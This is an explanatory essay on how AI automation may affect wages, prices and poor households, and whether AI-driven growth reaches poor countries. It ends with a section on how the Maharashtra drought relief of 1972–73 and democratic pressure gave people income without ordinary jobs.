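Suppose a household earns 100 a month and spends 40 on rent, 30 on food and 30 on services that AI can largely take over, such as tutoring, bookkeeping and help with legal forms. If AI makes those services 90% cheaper, they cost 3, and the same purchases cost 40 + 30 + 3 = 73 in total. The household then has 27 to spare if its pay stays at 100, but is 3 short if its pay falls by 30% to 70.

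It breaks even with a pay cut of 27%:

break-even pay cut = share of spending that gets cheaper × fall in price

If a household spends 30% of its income on services whose price falls by 90%, it can still afford its old purchases only if its pay falls by no more than 27% (30% × 90%). Even if the services became free, the limit would be 30%, because the household spent only 30% of its income on them.

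This calculation may overstate the household's loss because it assumes that people keep buying exactly the same things. Services are now very cheap compared with housing, so the household might move to a flat that costs 36 and spend 4 on services, which would buy a third more services than it used to get. If it prefers that combination to the old one, it is better off despite the pay cut.

How much this helps depends on how willing people are to switch to the cheaper services. Textbooks often assume that people always divide their money in the same proportions, here 40:30:30. The household would then break even with a pay cut of about 50%. But it would have half as much housing and food as before and five times as many services, which few poor families would consider a fair exchange. If people switch half as readily, the break-even cut is about 37%.

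The share of spending that gets cheaper matters just as much. These households all see the same 90% fall in the price of services.

| Share of spending on these services | Break-even pay cut if purchases stay the same | Break-even pay cut if spending shares stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 21% |
| 3% | 2.7% | 7% |

A pensioner with a secure income has no pay to lose, so she gains from any fall in prices. But if a worker spends only 3% of her income on the services that get cheaper, her savings can make up for only a very small loss of pay.

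### Why machines can raise or lower wages

Economists usually study how machines affect pay by splitting jobs into tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe how automation takes over tasks that people used to do, reducing demand for their work. Automation also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more or have money left for other things, and firms still need people for the remaining tasks. Firms may also create new tasks for people, such as checking a machine's translation before a court relies on it. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower employment growth in the United States to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

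Workers can lose more from a mediocre machine than from an excellent one. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine does the same job for $19, she loses the job and customers save at most $1 an hour. If the machine does it for $2, she still loses the job, but customers can save up to $18, and spending that money elsewhere may create other jobs. Economists call the first case "so-so" automation.

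Wages can rise even when workers get a smaller share of what the economy produces. The average hourly wage is output per hour multiplied by labour's share of output. If output per hour rises from 50 to 70 while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, the wage rises from 30 to 35. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages in this way in all twelve rich countries it studied. It attributes about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

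The arithmetic is right, but the estimate depends on the unit used to measure capital, because Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. If capital is counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the logarithm becomes negative, and with the other numbers unchanged the American result changes sign. Autor and Kausik also warn that their result assumes competition. If labour's share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

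The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz worry that workers could become poorer in absolute terms. They summarise their research in *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. During the Industrial Revolution, mechanised spinning let a cotton worker produce about 500 times as much with less skill, and such innovations raised the overall demand for labour. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that AI will reduce that demand, especially for unskilled work. They add that even the Industrial Revolution took decades to help most workers, and that life expectancy fell at first.

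In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe wages as depending on whether automation spreads faster than the economy builds machines. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) Automating more tasks makes human work less scarce, while building more machines makes the work that only people can do scarcer again.

A simplified version of their model has 100 people, and every product needs the same amount of each task. A machine does as much as a person at any task it can do.

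| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 200 | 2 |
| 70% | 150 | 250 | 1 |
| 70% | 400 | 333 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 400 | 500 | 1 |

In the first row, machines can do half of the tasks and there are more than enough of them, so the number of people limits output. One more person would add 2 to output, and competition among employers pushes the wage up to 2. Then machines learn to do 70% of the tasks. There are too few machines to do all of these, so people still do some of them, and an extra person adds only as much as an extra machine. Output rises by a quarter, but the wage halves. Once the economy has 400 machines, the number of people limits output again and the wage rises to 3.3. But if machines can do every task, building more of them never brings the wage back up.

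Actual wages would change less abruptly than this. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation within five or twenty years brings growth about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse. They find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about full automation. Employers would pay a bookkeeper no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace her. Her pay would therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. But Restrepo argues that workers' total wages could not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could do better by setting up a separate economy without AI.

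This protects workers less than it seems to, because Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computing power. In the simplified model, 100 people without machines would produce 100 and earn 1 each, which is also what they earn in the table's last row. His argument rules out a wage below 1, but people who earn 2 today because of machines already in use could still see their pay fall to 1. The argument also concerns total wages, so some workers could become much poorer.

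Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if land and energy are scarce, because people who left to set up an economy without AI would have to compete with AI companies for them. Combined income from wages and land would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

Other models suggest that some poor workers may be relatively safe. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take machines enormous amounts of computing power. People could therefore keep doing physical work for a long time. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), total labour income rises, and the people who gain are among the most and the least knowledgeable. Cleaners might then do better than clerks, unless many former clerks compete with them for work.

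### Where the savings go

Cheaper services leave people with money to spend on other things, some of which are in fixed supply. In the household example, each family saves 27. Suppose they all use half of that to bid for better flats in a city where no more can be built. Rent rises from 40 to 53.5, the extra goes to landlords, and the flats are no better on average. The household's old purchases now cost 86.5, so it could still afford them after a pay cut of up to 13.5%, rather than 27%.

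Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this would happen. In Song's simplest case, the total paid for the scarce good is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

p is the price of the scarce good, S is its fixed quantity, M is the economy's total resources apart from the scarce good, and qX is spending on the AI-made good. People split the rest of their spending between the scarce good and everything else in the fixed ratio β to γ. The price of the scarce good therefore rises only if total spending on the AI-made good falls. If services become ten times cheaper and people buy ten times as many, they spend the same amount on services and have nothing extra to spend on flats. Song used AI extensively in writing the paper and notes that its proofs still need a final human check, but this equation follows directly from the fixed ratio.

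If tenants' pay falls by as much as the cost of what they buy, they also have no spare money to bid up rents. Rents could still rise if well-paid AI engineers moved in, as in the earlier example of the office cleaner, or if the owners of AI companies bought property. Data centres also compete with households for electricity. Korinek and Suh find that a shortage of inputs such as minerals could slow growth and push wages down further.

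Computer chips are scarce too, but their owners may not earn unusually high returns for long. Korinek and Suh expect those returns to fall once firms have built enough computing capacity. Song shows that even if the number of chips is fixed, they can lose their scarcity value if better technology lets each one do more. Land is harder to add or replace, so its scarcity is a more lasting problem for tenants.

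### Young workers and AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job loss from AI in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

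An earlier version of the study, released by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in November 2025, found that employers had mainly employed fewer young people rather than cut their pay. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting it. The average pay cut is therefore a poor guide to what individuals lose. If one young worker in ten cannot find a job, the group's pay falls by 10% on average, but the worker without a job loses all of their pay, and no plausible fall in the price of services would make up for that.

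The 19% gap does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and 10 move from the first group to the second. The exposed group is now 18% smaller than the other, with 90 workers against 110, although everyone still has a job. The young people who moved might earn less than they had hoped, but employment figures would not show that.

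Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI. Studies of this kind combine employment records with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI (Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market*), so they don't necessarily show whether a particular employer uses it. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes Danish research that did look at employers. Early-career employment fell in exposed occupations there too, but the firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the fall. An Australian government report found that employment for people starting work had mostly held up. Leigh also cites research that attributes most of the American slowdown to working from home, which makes it harder to train new staff.

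According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the main cause, because ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because few years have passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

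AI probably explains part of the American gap, which has widened steadily and is largest where AI can replace people. The Danish results are a good reason to doubt that AI explains all of it.

Experiments with people who already have jobs are more encouraging for beginners. Leigh describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant that had learned from earlier conversations, including those of the firm's best workers. Productivity rose by 15% on average and by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six. In another experiment, in which nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem, AI closed about three quarters of the gap between those with more education and those with less.

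In Kenya and Sierra Leone, by contrast, AI helped stronger entrepreneurs and pupils more than weaker ones. The difference may arise because a support agent gets a suggested reply to a particular customer, while a shopkeeper has to judge which of several general suggestions suits her shop.

Higher productivity does not guarantee beginners higher pay. If agents solve 30% more problems an hour and customers have no more problems than before, 77 agents can do the work of 100. The same assistant could make new agents better at their jobs and lead a firm to hire fewer of them. An employer could also respond by paying experienced agents less, which would make wages more equal without helping beginners.

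When AI does a task instead of assisting a worker, some of the income moves from workers to the owners of capital. Leigh cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so wealthier households gain most. Overall income inequality could therefore rise even if wages become more equal.

### Cheap AI and shop prices

Stanford's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But most of what households buy comes from businesses, whose prices fall only if AI cuts their costs and they pass on the savings.

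French firms expect larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices, according to a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms conducted early this year (Genre and Parpais, 2026). They also expect a moderate fall in employment. About two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of those users had seen any gain in productivity.

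That would be the worst combination for workers, with less work available and nothing cheaper to buy. But firms rarely plan to cut prices, and many do so only when a competitor forces them to. Even without price cuts, goods become more affordable if prices rise more slowly than they would have without AI. The survey is therefore weak evidence about prices in 2029, though it suggests that customers have not yet gained much.

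Competition can lower prices only by as much as AI lowers costs. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of a restaurant's costs, free bookkeeping makes a meal at most about 2% cheaper, because most of the cost is still food, rent, and the wages of cooks and waiters. The companies that supply the AI could also keep the savings. Leigh warns that if banks, shops and factories all depend on a few providers, those providers could collect something like a toll from the whole economy.

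### What poor households buy

Poor people spend most of their money on things that AI has not made much cheaper. In a 2007 study of 13 countries, the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found that food typically took up 56 to 78% of spending in extremely poor rural households. In the United States, the poorest fifth of households spend about two fifths of their budgets on housing. Cheaper translation or bookkeeping therefore saves poor people almost nothing, whereas the Green Revolution helped many poor families by lowering the price of grain.

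Poor families' budgets do not capture everything AI could give them. A family that has never been able to afford a tutor spends nothing on tutoring, so a calculation based on its spending shows no gain when tutoring becomes free, even though its children may learn more. Better schooling could be AI's greatest benefit for poor families in the next few years, but it cannot replace lost wages until the children are old enough to work.

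The employment studies also provide little information about poor households, because they count jobs rather than measure whether families can afford food and rent. An unemployed young programmer whose parents can support her counts the same in the figures as a call-centre worker who was supporting four relatives when she lost her job. Payroll records also leave out people who work for themselves, including most street traders and small farmers.

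AI has probably changed little so far for most of the very poorest, who live by physical work and spend their money on food and shelter. Some could still lose income indirectly, as Sen's barber did when his customers became poorer. For example, a woman who sells lunches outside an office block could lose sales if the people who work there lose their jobs.

Larger price cuts on food and housing would probably require machines that can farm and build cheaply. Those machines would compete with farm labourers and construction workers. A labourer would gain if the price of food and shelter fell faster than her wage. But if nobody hired her, she would need land, savings or a transfer to get even very cheap food.

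## Would AI-driven growth in rich countries reach poor ones?

A farm labourer in Mali could gain from AI she never uses, if growth in rich countries brings her cheaper imports, better medicines or more demand for what Mali sells. History suggests she could wait a very long time. Coefficient Giving puts income per head in Britain at about five times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times Mali's today. The Industrial Revolution did eventually reach Mali, but the country has still not caught up after its late start.

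Economists have begun to model whether AI will repeat this pattern. In some models, poor countries fall much further behind, while in another, their wages catch up with those of rich countries.

### How a delay becomes a gap

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) assumes that AI speeds up growth in the richest economies and that poor countries get the same boost some years later. Coefficient Giving, where Latham-Proença makes grants, uses a cycling race to explain why the income gap would widen under this assumption. Two riders who are 30 seconds apart have 300 metres between them at 10 metres a second. When they speed up to 20 metres a second on a downhill stretch, the same 30 seconds becomes 600 metres, even if both are pedalling equally hard.

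The delay comes from the cost of machines relative to wages. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it for less than a worker is paid. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it might replace a worker who costs $65,000, saving the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, it would replace a worker who costs $2,000, and the employer would lose $48,000. The robot would probably also cost more to use in Lilongwe, where loans are expensive, power is unreliable and few engineers could repair it.

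As machines get cheaper, they eventually undercut workers in Malawi too. The delay in years is

D = h × log₂ r

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and r is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. If the ratio is ten times higher, machine costs have to fall to a tenth before firms there automate the same task. That takes about 3.3 halvings, so if costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years.

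Nobody has measured that tenfold disadvantage. Latham-Proença chose the ten-year delay first, based partly on Comin and Mestieri's history of how technologies spread, and then calculated the disadvantage it implied. He also warns against inferring the disadvantage directly from wages. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but she also handles fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less.

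In his central scenario, machines take over every task in rich countries within 15 years, and growth there climbs from 2% to 18% a year. The gap that the delay creates stops widening after 25 years, when it has reached

income without the delay ÷ income with the delay = e^(B × D)

B, the boost to annual growth, is 16 percentage points and D is ten years, so the ratio is e^1.6, or about 5. Average income in poor countries ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted AI as early as rich ones.

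Under the model's equations, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China still rises from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 over the 25 years. It would reach about $7,800 without AI, and about $108,000 if AI's effect on growth were not delayed. But AI adds nothing to growth in poor countries for the first ten years, so people who are already hungry would wait at least that long for it to raise their incomes.

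These results depend heavily on how fast rich countries grow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and think 4 to 5% is more reasonable. They expect AI to spread slowly, note that most work is physical, and think people will spend more on whatever stays scarce. The table applies the formula to slower growth and to a shorter delay.

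| Growth in rich countries once AI has spread | Poor countries' income after a ten-year delay, as a share of income with no delay | The same after a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (machines take over every task) | 20% | 45% |
| 12.1% (three quarters of the tasks people do now) | 36% | 60% |
| 7.7% (half of those tasks) | 57% | 75% |
| 5% (the top of Moll and Imas's range) | 74% | 86% |

Even at 5% growth, a ten-year delay would cost poor countries about a quarter of the income they could have had. This loss is serious, but much smaller than the one in the central scenario.

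The comparison with immediate adoption also exaggerates what better policy could achieve. Part of the delay exists because labour is cheap, and an employer in Lilongwe who hires a person for $2,000 instead of buying a robot for $50,000 is making the right choice. Governments can address delays caused by tariffs, power cuts and expensive loans, but they have no reason to want employers to buy robots before it is worthwhile.

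Nothing in the model closes the gap once it has opened. Coefficient Giving points out that if the AI boost were temporary, poor countries would keep growing quickly for some years after rich ones slowed, and would catch up. If growth stayed at 18% everywhere, the gap would be permanent.

### A model in which wages converge

The Heckscher-Ohlin model, which economists have used for about a century to study how trade affects pay, implies nearly the opposite about wages. In this model, each country specialises in goods that need what it has plenty of. Rich countries have plenty of skilled workers and might sell machine tools, while poor countries have plenty of unskilled workers and might sell shirts. Both sell into the same world market, so pay for the same kind of work ends up the same everywhere. Rich countries in the model are richer only because more of their people do skilled work.

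If AI can do skilled work, its effect is like that of a huge increase in the number of skilled workers. Skilled workers' pay falls, while unskilled workers' pay rises because their work becomes relatively scarce. Since most people in poor countries do unskilled work, average wages there move closer to those in rich countries.

But AI also generates AI rents, the income above cost that goes to the owners of models, chips, data centres and other scarce inputs to AI, most of whom are in rich countries. Suppose 20 people live in the rich North and 80 in the poor South, and each region has 16 skilled workers. Skilled work pays 40 and unskilled work 20. Then AI does the work of another 120 skilled workers, and both kinds of work now pay 30. If AI costs almost nothing to run, its owners collect 30 for each of those 120, or 3,600 in total.

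| | Average in the North | Average in the South | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages before AI | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Wages after AI | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Wages and AI rents, if the South owns 20% of AI | 174 | 39 | 4.5 |
| Wages and AI rents, if the South owns two thirds of AI | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |

Even though wages converge completely, the income gap triples if the South owns only a fifth of AI. The South would have to own two thirds just to keep the gap from growing, because it divides its share among four times as many people as the North. Other assumptions would shift this threshold somewhat, but poor countries are far below it, with only a few per cent of the world's AI capital. Hosting a foreign company's data centre would do little to change this, because the company's payments for land and electricity would not grow as AI became more valuable.

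The South's average income still rises, from 24 to 39. An unskilled worker there gains even if she owns no AI, because her pay rises from 20 to 30. But an accountant in Lagos, whose pay falls from 40 to 30, loses a quarter of her income unless she receives some of the rents.

The rents may also shrink. If AI companies compete hard enough, they will charge little more than it costs to run their models, and most of the 3,600 will go to customers in both regions as lower prices. Open-weight models push prices down, though only a few firms make the best chips. How strong competition will be is uncertain, and it matters as much to the result as skills do.

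The model is unrealistic in several ways. A nurse in Malawi earns far less than a nurse in Norway for similar work, which the model rules out. Research attributes only about half of the income differences between countries to skills. If AI mostly makes skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, their pay will rise, and countries that have more of them will pull further ahead.

### When robots replace everyone

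*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models two countries that differ only in productivity, with robots that compete with workers of every kind. Workers in the more productive country earn more, so its firms save more by using robots. That country also has more of the ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment, that makes robots useful. When robots improve, it gains more because it already uses more of them.

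Investors then move money to the rich country, where returns on robots are highest. Output in the poor country falls for a while in absolute terms. This is worse than in Latham-Proença's model, where poor countries only have to wait for their gains.

Alonso and colleagues also consider robots that replace only unskilled workers. These robots could hurt a poor country by worsening its terms of trade, meaning what its exports can buy. Suppose the country sells 100 shirts at 10 each and buys 10 water pumps at 100 each. If robots elsewhere lower the price of a shirt to 7, the same shirts buy only 7 pumps. Sen's fisherman had the same problem when his catch bought less rice. In this version of the model, the poor country's output may fall permanently.

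This model and Heckscher-Ohlin could each be right at different times. AI can now do much of an accountant's work but cannot sew shirts cheaply, so unskilled pay may rise over the next few years, as one of the models predicts. If cheap and capable robots follow, poor countries could lose that gain. Coefficient Giving concedes that if AI never becomes good at physical work, poor countries could specialise in that work, since they have so many young workers.

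Money may start flowing towards rich countries well before robots are widely used. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, warns that heavy investment in AI could raise interest rates around the world and push some poor countries into default, which could hurt poor people who have never used AI. If a government owes 60% of its country's annual output and has to renew those loans at rates 2 percentage points higher, it pays an extra 1.2% of output every year, roughly what governments in low-income countries spend on health. Tadepalli trained as a development economist but admits to finding international finance hard to understand, so this is a warning more than a forecast.

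### Smaller effects in the trade models

Economists at the International Monetary Fund, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the World Trade Organization have built more detailed trade models, which start from how exposed each country's work is to AI and trace the effects through imports and exports. These economists generally find that growth in rich countries spills over to poorer ones, but only modestly and unevenly. In one model, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per head, depending on the country. Countries slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports, but find it harder to compete in the industries AI changes most.

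These models are far less alarming than Latham-Proença's, mostly because they assume much less growth. If AI added only 1 percentage point to annual growth, a ten-year delay in adopting it would leave a poor country with about 90% of the income it could have had. The IMF expects only small gains even from fast adoption. In its most favourable scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, AI raises output by about 4% in total over ten years, according to Coefficient Giving.

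The models also differ on whether poor countries lose anything outright.

| Model | Work that AI replaces | Main advantage of rich countries | Income in poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latham-Proença | Eventually all of it | They adopt AI years earlier | Rises, but late |
| Heckscher-Ohlin | Skilled work | They own most of the AI | Rises |
| Alonso and colleagues, main version | Work of every kind | High wages make robots pay sooner | Falls for a while |
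| Alonso and colleagues, second version | Unskilled work | Their exports keep their value | May fall permanently |
| IMF, OECD and WTO trade models | Mostly office work | More of their work is exposed to AI | Rises a little |

It also matters whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The World Bank thinks AI could assist a share of jobs in poorer countries not far below that in rich ones, which IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) reports as 18.7%. By that measure, poor countries have nearly as much to gain from AI that assists workers, if people there can use it.

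The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) is more pessimistic, because poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services, such as finance and consulting, where it expects AI to help most. *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* puts skilled knowledge workers at under 10% of the workforce in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 41% in rich ones. But the essay suggests that poor countries might gain more from AI that does a whole job by itself. A shopkeeper who could never hire a marketing team might hand the whole task to an AI system, though the same system would threaten marketing staff in London. The Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser is a reason for caution, since the weaker entrepreneurs did worse with it.

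### The threat to exports

Most countries that escaped poverty quickly in the past sixty years did so by selling goods to richer ones. South Korea, Taiwan and later China moved millions of people from farms into factories, and foreign customers bought from them because their labour was cheap. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy.

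Services are at risk first. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* reports that many African countries chose to build up outsourcing and information technology instead of building factories as East Asia did. Remote work for companies in rich countries pays two to four times as much as manufacturing. According to VoxDev, a development economics website, AI is likely to take over the simplest of this work fairly soon, including copy-editing, logo design and basic coding.

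VoxDev also reports the optimistic view that Indian workers will still be cheaper than their foreign rivals when both use AI. Suppose an American copy-editor costs $50 an hour and an Indian one costs $10. If AI doubles what each can do, the Indian copy-editor still costs a fifth as much per page. But if AI can do the job alone for $1, customers have no reason to hire either. India has largely moved on to more complicated services, where AI still needs people, but countries that are only now starting to sell services abroad would have begun with the simple jobs that are disappearing.

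Tadepalli agrees that this path to growth is finished but thinks economists overrated it. India and, to a lesser extent, the Philippines made it work, but that does not show that Ghana or Rwanda could have. The economist Dani Rodrik favours services that people sell at home, such as transport and retail, which are safer from AI. Tadepalli objects that a country cannot have much of a transport industry if it makes few goods.

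The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, notes that manufacturing's share of employment is already shrinking in many developing countries as factories rely more on machines, and that AI and robots have started to arrive even in Bangladesh. If a robot could sew a shirt cheaply in Ohio, an American company would have little reason to order it from Dhaka. No such robot exists yet, so the threat to factory work is less immediate than the threat to call centres.

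Some countries export workers instead, and depend partly on the money those workers send home. Murugan (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, compares 141 countries and finds that jobs in rich countries are much more exposed to AI than jobs in poorer ones. Tajikistan's jobs are less exposed than average, but money sent from Russia, which is highly exposed, equals 37% of Tajikistan's output. When Murugan counts this income, Tajikistan's exposure rises above average. This may overstate the danger, because many Tajik migrants work in construction, which AI does not yet threaten. Still, a village can lose its income because of automation in another country.

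Few of the poorest people work in call centres or garment factories. A fall in exports would still affect them, because exports pay for imported fuel, fertiliser and medicine, and because factory workers often support relatives on farms.

### Ideas and machines

How the benefits of AI spread between countries may matter more than anything else in these models. If the benefits come mainly as machines, each country has to buy its own, but if they come as ideas, such as a better crop variety or the formula for a vaccine, a poor country can copy what a rich one paid to discover. Coefficient Giving accepts that poor countries could catch up quickly if growth came mainly from ideas that anyone could copy, but thinks it unwise to count on that.

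Tadepalli expects most of AI's long-run effect to come from what it helps people invent. Agricultural research, for example, concentrates on American crops and conditions because research on poor countries' crops is rarely profitable. If AI made breeding and testing much cheaper, that research could become worthwhile. This would be a large improvement for African farmers, who have had a long wait for the Green Revolution. Latham-Proença's model omits such gains, and they are the best reason to think it is too pessimistic.

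Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that whether poorer countries catch up depends less on access to AI than on their capacity to use new knowledge productively. A technology can spread widely without making the countries that receive it as productive as the ones that invented it. A country probably needs less of this capacity to use a vaccine or a seed than to run an automated factory.

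### How poor countries could shorten the delay

In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026), Latham-Proença, writing as Rafael Proenca, has since argued that poor countries should try to own as many AI-equipped machines as they can. Governments should find out what stops local firms from investing in these machines, and remove it. Firms that invest would then earn more and could reinvest the money. Tadepalli summarises the priorities as making it easier to import machines such as self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots, and finding the money to pay for them.

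If machine costs halve every three years, the delay formula implies that a country that halves its cost disadvantage, say from tenfold to fivefold, cuts its delay by three years. In the central scenario, its income would then reach about a third of what immediate adoption would bring, instead of a fifth. Abolishing a 20% tariff on machines would shorten the delay by a little over nine months. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption across the developing world at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of annual world output, but that figure assumes the full 18% growth.

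Tadepalli points out that machines have one advantage over education, which is speed. A ship can deliver tractors in weeks, while a government that builds schools waits many years for the results. Paying for machines is harder, especially if AI has already raised interest rates. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models Latin American countries as economies that import AI and borrow from abroad at interest rates that rise with their debts. In such a country, each machine a firm buys on foreign credit makes the next loan more expensive.

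The alternative is to raise the money at home. Several East Asian governments did this by keeping interest on savings very low so that businesses could borrow cheaply. It worked, but at savers' expense. If a household earns 1% on its savings while prices rise by 5%, the savings lose about 4% of their value every year, and a poor household usually has no better place to put its money.

The plan also does less for workers than the older kind of growth did. A textile factory had to hire people, so part of the new income went to them as wages without any decision by the government. The income from a self-driving tractor goes to its owner. Tadepalli therefore expects redistribution to become the most important economic question in developing countries, and doubts that their governments will do enough of it. Mali could narrow its income gap with Britain by importing thousands of these tractors,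 while labourers who used to plough for wages earned less than before.

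## What could give people a claim on output without a wage?

A labourer who loses his ploughing work to a self-driving tractor needs another way to get food. Optimists usually say that the government will tax the tractor's owner and support the labourer. Governments have done something similar on a huge scale when drought left rural people without work, but only for months at a time.

### Maharashtra, 1972–73

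The rains failed three years running in Maharashtra, a state in western India with more than 50 million people. By 1972–73 the cereal harvest had fallen to 49 kilos per person, about a third of its level in the late 1950s, and farm jobs had disappeared along with the crops.

The state government offered paid work to anyone who turned up. At the peak, in May 1973, nearly five million people were building roads, digging irrigation works or breaking stone. In one district they made up 35% of the rural population. The government paid very low wages, in cash. In mid-1973 they averaged 1.90 rupees a day, which bought just under a kilo of grain. Someone who worked 25 days a month could feed about two people at the reduced amounts everyone was eating.

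Workers were supposed to buy 12 kilos of grain a month each from government shops, but the shops had only 3 or 4 kilos per worker. Traders supplied most of the rest, largely by smuggling, because India had banned private grain trade between states. Labourers' wages pushed grain prices in Maharashtra well above those in neighbouring states, which made smuggling profitable, and local officials let the lorries through.

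The higher prices also changed who went hungry. Farmers who had lost their crops had to buy grain too, and many ate less rather than sell their animals. The table shows monthly cereal consumption per person in the ten worst-hit districts.

| | 1967–68 | 1972–73 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger farmers | 15.6 kg | 12.8 kg | −18% |
| Small farmers | 13.4 kg | 11.1 kg | −17% |
| Farm labourers | 14.5 kg | 11.5 kg | −21% |

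In Bengal, wartime spending had let other people outbid the labourers for rice. In Maharashtra, the new spending went to the labourers, and nearly everyone shared the shortage. At least 70,000 more people than usual still died there, but that was far fewer than the millions who died in Bengal.

*Africa and India* (Sen, 1987) compares Maharashtra with the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, which had a famine in the same years. On official figures, Maharashtra had about 84 kilos of grain per person in 1973, while the Sahel never had less than about 138. But the official figure for Maharashtra leaves out smuggled grain, and household surveys suggest that people there ate about 140 kilos each. The state therefore probably had about as much food per person as the Sahel at its worst, rather than much less, which is still a strong result for its relief system.

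Sen usually prefers cash to food handouts because it arrives sooner, draws grain into the area and leaves the government with less to organise. Requiring recipients to work keeps out people who do not need the money, but it also excludes people too ill or disabled to work, so they need separate help.

### Elections and newspapers

Sen argues that political pressure forced the government to go to so much trouble. Members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973 alone, newspapers covered it constantly, and villagers who wanted work surrounded officials' offices until they got it. *Democracies and Famines* (2016) quotes Sen's general claim that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". A free press reports the hunger, the opposition blames the government for it, and voters can remove that government.

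Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) objects that Sen's claim that famines don't occur in functioning democracies allows no counterexamples, because his defenders can say that any democracy that has a famine was not functioning.

Two cases test the claim without relying on the definition. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) disputes it using Bihar, a poor Indian state where the 1966–67 harvest was about half the normal size. Bihar had elections and a free press, but the authorities did not declare a famine until 20 April 1967, at least two months after conditions met the official test. Politics caused the delay, particularly the general election that February. Relief, including American grain and free school meals for more than four million people, prevented mass starvation, but the prospect of an election seems to have given politicians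 a reason to delay admitting the problem.

Malawi is a harder case for Sen. Floods in early 2001 cut its maize crop by about 30%, and famine followed in 2002. Estimates of the deaths range from a few hundred to more than 46,000. Rubin (2008) points out in *The Malawi 2002 Famine* that international observers had judged the 1999 election substantially free and fair, and that the country had a lively press, although the government controlled the main radio stations. Rubin blames the government's bad relations with the foreign donors it depended on for help.

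Elections and newspapers seem to make governments try harder to prevent famine, but they cannot supply money that a government doesn't have. They also work best when suffering is sudden and visible. Sen complains that Indian newspapers and opposition parties reacted quickly to starvation but tolerated everyday malnutrition "rather quietly". If AI takes people's jobs a few at a time, their hardship may be more like everyday malnutrition than famine.

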